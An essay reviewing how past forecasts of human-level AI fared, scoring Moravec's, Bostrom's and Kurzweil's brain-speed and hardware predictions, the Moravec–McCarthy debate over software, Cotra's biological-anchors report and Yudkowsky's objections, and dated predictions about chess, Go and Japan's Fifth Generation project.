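Moravec did once give 2010 as the date for intelligent machines, but in *The Endless Frontier*, ten years before *Mind Children*. He observed that evolution took about 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to people. Technology seemed to take 30 years for each comparable step, reaching electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980. "By analogy", he wrote, there ought to be "truly smart machines by 2010". If this means human-level machine intelligence, the prediction was wrong. His argument was not based on computing power, and the choice of three steps of equal length was arbitrary.

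David Waltz published his forecast in 1988, in the *Artificial Intelligence* issue of the journal *Daedalus*. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. The hardware forecast cannot be judged without knowing the price of the hardware, because by 2017 the fastest supercomputers had passed most estimates of the brain's speed, while home computers had passed only the lower ones.

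### Three forecasts from the late 1990s

Moravec raised his estimate again in 1998. He wrote that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections on each image and handles ten images a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

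Moravec checked his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the brain were ten times faster than Moravec estimated, the match would imply that Kasparov applied a three-hundredth of his brainpower, which would sound plausible too.

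Moravec predicted that home computers would match the brain's processing power, which he put at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030. He based the date on a record of some 150 calculating machines made since 1900. The amount of computing that a given sum bought had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

Many people in the chip industry doubted that the trend could last. In 1996 scientific magazines and newspapers carried articles warning that progress might end within a decade, because transistors would soon be so small that electrons leaked out of them. Moravec pointed out that engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s and then solved every problem they had listed. Chips did keep improving, as he predicted. He also expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing ordinary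 transistors, but manufacturers kept shrinking and reshaping the ordinary ones instead.

Bostrom's 1998 paper, which predicted superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, gave two estimates of the brain's speed. The lower was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, which assumes that programmers can find efficient substitutes for whole groups of neurons. The higher, roughly 10¹⁷, assumes that a computer must simulate the signals between individual neurons. Bostrom calculated it from 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals per second over each connection and 5 bits per signal.

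The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ about sixteen. Allowing for a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Two IBM machines passed these speeds within his ranges, Blue Gene/L in 2005 and Summit in 2018.

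In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He expected supercomputers to reach this around 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer around 2020.

The fastest supercomputer in late 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, had about an eighth of the speed Kurzweil had forecast. In 2013 its successor, Tianhe-2, became the first to exceed his figure on the standard benchmark. Three years is a small error for a forecast made so far ahead. His forecast for personal computers was much less accurate. In 2020 Nvidia sold a graphics card that did 30 trillion operations per second for $699, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. This was about 1/470 of what Kurzweil had forecast, or about 1/300 after adjusting for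 inflation.

Kurzweil had been more cautious in an earlier magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, which put the doubling time at 18 months. If a $1,000 computer managed about 500 MIPS in 1998, it needed about 25 more doublings to reach 2 × 10¹⁶, which would have taken until the mid-2030s at that rate. Reaching it by 2020 required an average doubling time of less than a year. Kurzweil believed that the pace of doubling was itself speeding up, and projected the acceleration of the 1980s and 1990s into the next century.

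The table scores each forecast using the forecaster's own estimate of the brain's processing power, so it mainly tests how well forecasters predicted the price and speed of computers.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date predicted | Date reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million | 1986 | by 2004 | miss |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² | $10 million | about 2000 | about 1998 | hit |
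| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 | hit |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | by 2030 | 2017 | hit |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | before 2030 | 2025, in 1998 dollars | hit |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | hit |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 | hit |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | fastest supercomputer | about 2010 | 2013 | miss |
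| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2020 | not yet | miss |

Six correct forecasts out of nine is a good result, but the nine are not independent. Five are Moravec's, Bostrom borrowed one of Moravec's figures, and all the forecasters extended much the same trend. Moravec in 1976 and Kurzweil in 1999, who made the two wrong forecasts for cheap or fairly cheap machines, both assumed that prices would fall faster than they had on average in the past. The forecasts that kept closer to the long-run rate did better.

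### How fast prices fell

Moravec's 1998 forecast for home computers is the most borderline case in the table. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars), has a peak speed of about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, just over 10¹⁴. That price covers only the card, and many buyers paid more, so a stricter judge could call the forecast open until 2030.

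It also depends on counting a graphics card as a computer. Moravec measured speed in the instructions of general-purpose processors, which perform a few complicated tasks at a time, whereas a graphics chip performs thousands of simple operations at once. In 2020 one of the fastest desktop processors, AMD's Threadripper 3990X, ran at about 2.4 million MIPS and cost around $4,000, which is a fortieth of Moravec's target speed at four times his target price. The graphics card still seems the fairer comparison, because his estimate rests on detecting edges in images, which graphics chips do well.

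In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) plotted the price-performance of machines from 1900 to 1997 and found growth "faster than exponential", but the acceleration did not continue. Although Kurzweil claimed in his column that the 18-month doubling had held since the start of the century, Moravec's record shows that mechanical calculators improved only a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years.

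After 2000 the doubling time lengthened again. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Progress in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has since been slower still. Between the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, operations per second per dollar at launch prices rose by a factor of 3.2.

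Over the whole period from 1998 to 2025, however, the average doubling time was about 18 months. In real terms, $1,000 bought roughly 500 MIPS in 1998 and 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2025, a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings in 27 years. Much of that gain came from the one-off move from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Few forecasters between 1970 and 2000 foresaw the move, but a forecast that assumed a doubling every 18 months would still have been about right.

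Estimates based on the price of single chips understate the cost of matching the brain's processing power. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) took a table of the cheapest computing available each year and scaled it up to 30 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second), which it called roughly the consensus figure for the brain. The article warned that this was a highly theoretical exercise. A real machine needs hundreds of chips working in parallel, with power supplies, cooling and wiring that add greatly to the cost. At the RTX 5090's launch price, the cards alone for 30 petaflops would cost about $570,000.

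### How fast the brain is

The brain estimates are much harder to score, because no event can show that one is right. Moravec's estimate rose tenfold with each revision, from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, and Kurzweil's was 200 times Moravec's last figure.

The disagreement comes mainly from the method of scaling rather than from biology. In 1998 Moravec switched from scaling up the retina by neuron count to scaling it up by volume, arguing that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the figures in his paper that year, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons multiplies the retina's billion operations by 1,000 and gives 10¹². Scaling by volume multiplies them by 100,000 and gives 10¹⁴, which is a hundred times higher.

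The estimate also depends on how much of the brain's detail a computer must copy. Moravec's 10¹⁴ allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Moravec (2000) describes a trade-off in *Ripples and Puddles*. Copying every neuron takes far more computing but avoids the need to work out clever substitutes for what the neurons do. Copying the brain's abilities at a more abstract level might take so little computing that existing computers would be enough, as AI traditionalists believed, if anyone could find the programs. So there may be no single speed at which a computer matches the brain, and a forecast that gives one also depends on an assumption about software.

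The most thorough recent estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy after he consulted neuroscientists. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals that pass between neurons each second (10¹³ to 10¹⁵) by the operations he allowed for each (1 to 100), which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

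Nearly all the old estimates fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and only Moravec's first, 10¹², is lower. The higher estimates from the 1990s may rest partly on overestimates of how often neurons fire. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection and Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second, whereas Carlsmith assumed an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith's range still reaches as high as their estimates because he allowed for more connections and up to 100 operations per signal.

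Some results change if the brain is assumed to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, rather than the figures the forecasters used. IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to pass that speed on the standard benchmark in 2008. The date Moravec gave in 1988 for a supercomputer would then hold for the fastest machine in the world, but not for one costing $10 million, since Roadrunner cost more than ten times as much. At the RTX 5090's launch price, 10¹⁵ operations per second costs about $19,000, so prices have to fall by a factor of 19 for a $1,000 computer to reach that speed. If the speed a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, that will take until the middle of the 2030s, which would make Moravec's dates of 2028 to 2030 several years too early.

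Less precise arithmetic would bring the date forward. AI chips are fast largely because they calculate with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and sells for around $30,000. Signals in the brain are noisy, so matching its processing may not require 32-bit precision.

Even with known prices, uncertainty about the brain's processing power still leaves the date of parity unclear. At the same card price, matching the low end of Carlsmith's range costs about $190 and matching the high end about $1.9 million. If prices keep halving every two and a half years, home computers would reach the two ends 33 years apart. They reached the low end in 2017 and would reach the high end in the early 2050s.

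## Whether hardware or software was the obstacle

Computers matched most estimates of the brain's speed at roughly the dates the better forecasts gave, but nobody had a human-level program to run on them. Moravec and McCarthy had argued in 1976 about whether fast enough hardware should lead to such a program. Moravec thought the obstacle was that computers were a million times too slow, while McCarthy thought they were already fast enough and blamed a lack of ideas.

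McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power. But he called it "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, meaning methods that replace cleverness with a huge amount of calculation. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to process an image in a tenth of a second, so it should manage one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. If speed was the only obstacle, Moravec could run a computer overnight and demonstrate that it understood a single picture. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

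It was fair to question whether hardware was the obstacle, since a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer, only later. But researchers find the right program by running versions of it and changing them. At two days a run, ten thousand attempts would take about 55 years. Slow hardware can therefore also keep researchers from learning what to program.

McCarthy's 1977 range of "five to 500 years" fits his belief that the wait depended on ideas nobody had yet had, but it does not indicate which part of the range is likelier. If every year between 1982 and 2477 was equally likely, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 was about 9%. If a wait of five to ten years was as likely as one of ten to twenty, or of 200 to 400, the chance was about 50%. The range is consistent with both assumptions. It was a good reason for a planner in 1977 not to count on AI by any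 particular date, but a scorer cannot give McCarthy credit for much else.

### Other views on software

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought McCarthy's approach could not work. McCarthy wanted to write down what people know as statements in logic, so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that most everyday knowledge does not consist of statements. People know how close to stand to a stranger without following a rule. Any such rule would need further rules about when it applies, for example in a lift or at a funeral, and those would need rules too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this endless chain because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime in a culture, so some features of a situation simply matter to them.

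Dreyfus gave no date, but his argument implies that rule-based programs would do well at narrow, formal tasks and stall elsewhere. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart said that neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, deserved a proper chance. But they suspected that a network would need the brain's size and structure, and even a humanlike body and human needs, before it could generalise as people do.

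James Lighthill's 1973 report gave a mathematical reason for the field's disappointments, which he called the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, it has ten billion possible ten-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would need about three hours to check all the ten-step plans and three million years to check all the twenty-step plans. This also matters for Moravec's argument, because a machine a million times faster could look only six steps further ahead.

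Lighthill reported that respected scientists had written to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000. He did not believe them and expected the field to split, with automation moving closer to the industries that used it and models of the nervous system to biology and psychology.

The 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott described an "AI winter" was mainly about money and expectations. McDermott said that researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years felt uneasy because the public and investors expected too much. The boom depended on expert systems, which contain only the knowledge that people have entered. His worst case assumed that this software would not do what had been promised, however cheap computers became.

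Douglas Lenat agreed that such programs were brittle but thought he could fix them. In 1984 he began Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. The project aimed to write down by hand the common knowledge that other programs lacked, such as that people stay dead after they die. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He planned to finish most of the manual work by the mid-1990s. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest by itself. This was the easiest of the software forecasts to check, because Lenat gave an amount of work and a date.

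Cyc missed its target. By 1994 it had about a million entries, four times the number in the 1986 estimate, and still could not learn on its own by reading. By 2017 it had more than 24 million entries and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat was right that a program needs broad everyday knowledge to understand language, but language models acquired that knowledge by reading, with no handwritten foundation. In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat was still arguing that such models needed something like Cyc to make their reasoning trustworthy.

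### How the argument turned out

The methods that succeeded were learning methods, and they needed far more computation than anyone could buy in 1976. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its main ingredients dated from the 1980s, except for graphics chips fast enough to train it and more than a million labelled photographs. This supports Moravec, because old ideas began to work once the machines were fast enough.

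McCarthy also had a point, because researchers in 1976 did not have those ideas in usable form. The standard method for training networks with many layers became widely known only in 1986, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Yudkowsky doubts that extra computation could have replaced such inventions. If better methods had merely made computers 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, researchers could reproduce any 2021 result with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing power, but he clearly thinks they could not.

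*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives figures from the research group Epoch AI for the years after 2020. The computation used to train leading models grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as productive each year. Together, these amount to almost elevenfold growth a year in effective computation. Measured in doublings, hardware supplied about 54% of that growth and software 46%. Moravec would not have predicted all of the hardware share, because he extrapolated the falling price of computing, and part of the growth came from companies spending more money and training for longer.

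Nobody can disprove McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1976 were already powerful enough for machine intelligence, because someone might still discover a program that achieves it on them. Present methods need far more computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at the evaluation group METR, estimates in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that a leading model performs perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word). A PDP-10 would need four and a half days to produce one token and about two months to produce a ten-word sentence.

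The sceptics were more accurate about rules than about learning. Dreyfus was right that handwritten rules would not produce fluent conversation. But the networks that now converse fluently have no bodies or human needs and learned mostly from text. He might have replied that their remaining weaknesses are where he would have expected them. In August 2026 Cotra noted that AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but she knew of no AI that had organised an ordinary wedding for a hundred guests. She blamed this on a lack of reliability and judgement.

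The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described is a real obstacle for programs that search blindly. Researchers got round it by training neural networks to pick out the few promising moves, as DeepMind did for the board game Go in 2016. Lighthill was right to disbelieve the scientists who wrote to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines could exceed human intelligence by 2000.

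The failures of the 1980s are fairly weak evidence that software was the obstacle. Researchers' computers became cheaper over that decade but stayed at about 1 MIPS, so the expert-system boom did not show what the same people could have done with a thousand times the computing power. Cyc is stronger evidence, because Lenat's team exceeded its planned quantity of knowledge without getting the expected result.

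### What Moravec said in 2026

Moravec withdrew from public life a few years after his last book, *Robot*, came out in 1999. Gwern (2026), a pseudonymous essayist who had tried to reach him for an interview, notes that Moravec agreed in April 2026 to speak to another journalist for an article expected in *New York* magazine. In July, Huxiu published a Chinese account of the conversation, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) (roughly, "He was the first to predict AI's development correctly 40 years ago, and now he has finally spoken again").

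According to Huxiu, Moravec, who is 77, thinks AI is broadly on the track he predicted and will not take much longer. He said his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote books and spoke in public. By his account, McCarthy believed that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions a second was enough for human-level intelligence. Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* was ten million times higher.

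Moravec admitted that he had made one large mistake in expecting engineers to build advanced AI from purpose-made modules, with each ability written into the program. He had not expected networks that develop their abilities from data, and he was astonished by how quickly they came to pass the Turing test. In the 1980s he worked on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University as Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop modern neural networks, but he did not take Hinton's work seriously. He compared it to a cargo cult, whose followers build bamboo control towers and wait for aircraft to land, because he thought Hinton was copying the outward form of the brain without understanding how it worked.

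Moravec was not alone in this. Wright (2026), a journalist who interviewed Hinton in 1983, recalls that mainstream researchers then tried to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, and that Hinton's approach was outside the mainstream. Huxiu points out that other researchers had used much the same argument against Moravec himself. They thought that matching the brain's speed was useless without understanding the brain. Both times, the objection sounded reasonable but turned out to matter less than people thought.

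Moravec's hardware dates are fairly described as "on track," and his date for common robots with human intelligence, 2038, has not yet arrived. Robots have developed more slowly. Moravec told the interviewer that his newest robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s. His mistake about software also changed his view of the outcome. He had supposed that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and write them into the program, but he now thinks nobody can control neural networks so completely.

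### Running a mind and training one

Hardware parity refers to the speed needed to run an intelligence that already exists. Developers also have to train a neural network by showing it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its internal settings after each batch. Training takes vastly more computation than producing one answer.

The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 reached the 10¹³ operations per second that Moravec had estimated for the brain in 1988. At Cotra's figure of 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a computer of that speed could in principle run a leading model of 2026 at 25 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. But it would have been far too slow to train the model. GPT-3, a much weaker model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which would have kept the cluster busy for about three centuries.

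Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy focused on training. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defines as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that she used the date when someone could afford the computation to train such a model as a stand-in for the date when it would arrive. She added that there were reasons to expect it earlier and later than that.

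Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much money developers would be willing to spend. The forecast date is the year when that money would buy enough operations to train the model.

The amount of computation required was hard to determine, so Cotra combined several estimates, or "anchors", drawn from biology. Some were based on the training needed for a network the size of the brain. The most extreme was the total computation in the brains of all animals in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that her combined estimate gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

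Cotra's approach also helps to explain why developers did not wait for cheap computers, as Moravec had expected them to. Moravec reasoned that nobody would spend millions to imitate one person, but this holds only if each machine runs one mind. Developers pay to train a model once and can then run copies of it for everyone, so even a very expensive training run may be worth the money.

### Yudkowsky's objection

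Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's error with a different number. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind with a given amount of knowledge. People can plot the first on a graph, but nobody can measure the second well, and people know almost nothing about the third. The computing power required falls as knowledge grows, while the supply rises, so the two must cross at some point. But nobody can plot how the requirement will fall, and knowing the brain's speed does not help.

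To argue that the brain's speed is the wrong guide, he compared it with the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of speeds only because they know less about computation than about energy.

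This goes a little too far. Energy use is almost no guide to what a machine can do, since a kettle uses a hundred times more power than a brain. But the number of operations a computer can perform does limit which programs it can run in a reasonable time, and the two months a PDP-10 needed for one sentence show that this limit matters in practice. Yudkowsky would accept that computing power matters to some degree, since he includes it among his three factors, but he denies that the forecast should be centered on the brain's figure.

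He also argued that biology-based estimates of the computation needed are more likely to be too high than too low, because researchers can use more efficient methods than evolution did and keep finding better ones. He sides with McCarthy here, since he is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. He notes that chips perform long chains of steps far faster than neurons. A forecast based on the methods of 2020 should therefore tend to be too late.

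His last objection was about psychology. Cotra's median was about thirty years away, and he cited a "law", which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years in the future. He gives Vinge's 1993 paper as the source, but it reports a weaker remark by Platt, that enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years.

In the interview *Hans Moravec* (1998), the website Robot Books asked Moravec why human-level robots were still forty years away when he had already said forty years in *Mind Children*, and whether this was going to be like fusion power. Moravec answered, "Patience." The question was based on a misreading. *Mind Children* had allowed fifty years from 1988, so both forecasts gave the same date, 2038.

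### The replies

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec responds with a good argument. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced general intelligence with about this much computation, so human engineers should be able to do it with a similar amount, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, the supercomputers of the time should already match the vision and agility of spiders. This is a sound objection to the claim that abilities appear as soon as the hardware does, but a weaker one to the claim that they appear within a decade or two, which is about as precise as Moravec's real forecasts were.

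Defenders of Cotra's report answered that it did not depend on the methods of 2020 being the ones that succeed. They argued that if developers will be able to afford a transformative model by some date with known methods, better methods can only bring that date forward, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. This defence is reasonable, and it largely accepts Yudkowsky's point about the direction of the error. It fits less easily with the report's 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which readers naturally took as a best guess.

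The weakest part of the essay is the claim in its subtitle that the method is "The Trick That Never Works". Its main example is a forecast of strong AI in 2010 that *Mind Children* probably does not contain. Kurzweil's and Cotra's dates for human-level or transformative AI are still in the future. Few brain-based forecasts have reached their target dates, so the record cannot show that the method always fails.

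### How Cotra's dates have fared

Every date in the 2020 report is still in the future, so its forecasts can't be scored yet. However, Cotra has changed her dates several times since. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. This is some evidence against the thirty-year law. If people always put AI thirty years away, her median should have moved two years later between 2020 and 2022, but it moved about ten years earlier.

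In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's version with the figures that Epoch had since collected. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computing, but they had not accounted for longer training runs. They had also expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Together, these differences meant growth of 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the model.

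According to Astral Codex Ten, the distance to cover is about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take 22 years to cover it, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would take 12. Correcting only the algorithm figure gives 13 years, so nearly all of the difference comes from software. With Epoch's numbers, Crox's version of the model gave a date of 2030.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the report. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not aim at it directly, and assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Matching AlexNet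 was an easy target by then, with most of the improvements already made, while the leading models still had plenty of room to improve.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He predicted that the estimated date would prove too late because methods would improve, and so far he looks right on both counts. But he expected the methods to change in kind, and Astral Codex Ten argues that this had not happened by 2026 and that steady improvements to the same approach were enough. The largest break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Yudkowsky also named few dates, and Astral Codex Ten found only an even-odds bet on 2030, which he made half in jest. His forecasts are therefore much harder to score than Cotra's.

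Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect. If transformative AI does arrive around 2030, that alone would not prove her badly calibrated, since unlikely things happen. But Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out a reason the figure was low. The model treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. Using a range of possible rates, including fast ones, would have given early dates more weight.

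On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her forecasts for 2025 and found that she had expected too much progress on most benchmarks and far too little growth in AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

By early 2026 Cotra thought her January forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In August she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of another researcher's forecasts, gives early 2030 as Cotra's date for when AI systems will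 matter more to a leading company's research than its human staff do. This date is second-hand and refers to a narrower milestone than transformative AI, so it does not directly replace the 2052 date.

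## Predictions of particular skills

Some forecasters predicted when machines would acquire particular skills, such as winning at chess, taking dictation or translating a document. These predictions are the best test of forecasting ability in this period, because most of their dates have passed and anyone can check whether the machine succeeded. They can also be too late, since a machine can master a game decades before people expect it to. Predictions of human-level machine intelligence before 2026 can only have been too early.

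The evidence is limited because only a few people named both a skill and a date, and hardly any gave a probability. Programs may also do a task very differently from how people do it, so someone who was right about chess could still be wrong about general intelligence.

### Chess and Go

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at the home of Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 (then worth $1,250) that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and Michie each took half of the bet, as Levy and Newborn recount in *The Levy Bet* (1982). Two more people joined the bet later.

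Levy thought no program was good enough for a formal match until 1977, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he played the strongest program, Chess 4.7, in Toronto and won. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3.5 to 1.5. In a 1979 letter, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, he reported that McCarthy, Michie and Seymour Papert had all paid promptly.

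McCarthy's bet with Levy is more informative than most forecasts of the time because the stakes were equal. Someone who takes such a bet to make money must think they will probably win, so McCarthy was presumably more than 50% confident. No program beat Levy in a match until Deep Thought won 4–0 in 1989, eleven years after the bet's deadline.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that any program strong enough would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to discuss poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought". Deep Blue, which could only play chess, disproved his guess in 1997 by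 beating Kasparov in a match. Hofstadter had given no date, so his error can't be measured in years.

Ray Kurzweil made the most accurate prediction about computer chess. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he wrote that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. He extrapolated from the ratings of the best programs, which were rising by about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly changed. Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997.

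After that match people looked for a harder game, and many chose Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programs could also judge a position roughly by counting the pieces, and nobody knew of a comparable shortcut for Go. In July 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who played Go, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at it.

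DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Hut's remark was reasonable if programs could improve only by searching more positions, but AlphaGo's neural networks let it search far fewer. Specialists did not expect such a win until shortly before it happened. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* in 2014 that beating a top professional might take ten years.

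| Forecast | Date predicted | Date it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats Levy | by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Hofstadter, 1979: no pure chess program beats everyone | never | 1997 | wrong, no date given |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a program beats the world chess champion | by 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
| Hut, 1997: a program beats people at Go | about 2097 or later | 2016 | about 81 years too late |

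Kurzweil had an advantage over the others because he was predicting only eight years ahead and extrapolating from a measurement of the skill itself. McCarthy had no such measurement in 1968, and Hut was guessing how long it would take to discover a new method.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments also set dates. Unlike a researcher's forecast, these targets help to win money, so planners have a reason to promise a lot. But the targets were specific, and both large programmes of the 1980s had ten-year deadlines.

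Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its planners wanted a computer that could perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, where one inference is a step such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. They hoped it would translate between Japanese and English with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to human translators. They also planned a typewriter that would take dictation with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, and systems that could interpret pictures.

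The engineers reached the lower end of the speed target but did not deliver the applications. The project's leaders dropped the work on everyday language or passed it to other bodies, one of which compiled electronic dictionaries. In June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that the project was ending without having met its most ambitious goals and that the Japanese government would give the software away to anyone who wanted it. By then ordinary workstations had improved so much that few customers had reason to buy specialized logic machines.

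Dictation came about five years late, in 1997, with an English program that had a 23,000-word vocabulary. Translation came about 24 years late. The planners did not define 90% accuracy precisely enough to give an exact date, but 2016 is a fair estimate. Google's translation service improved sharply that year when it moved to neural networks, which did not use logical inference.

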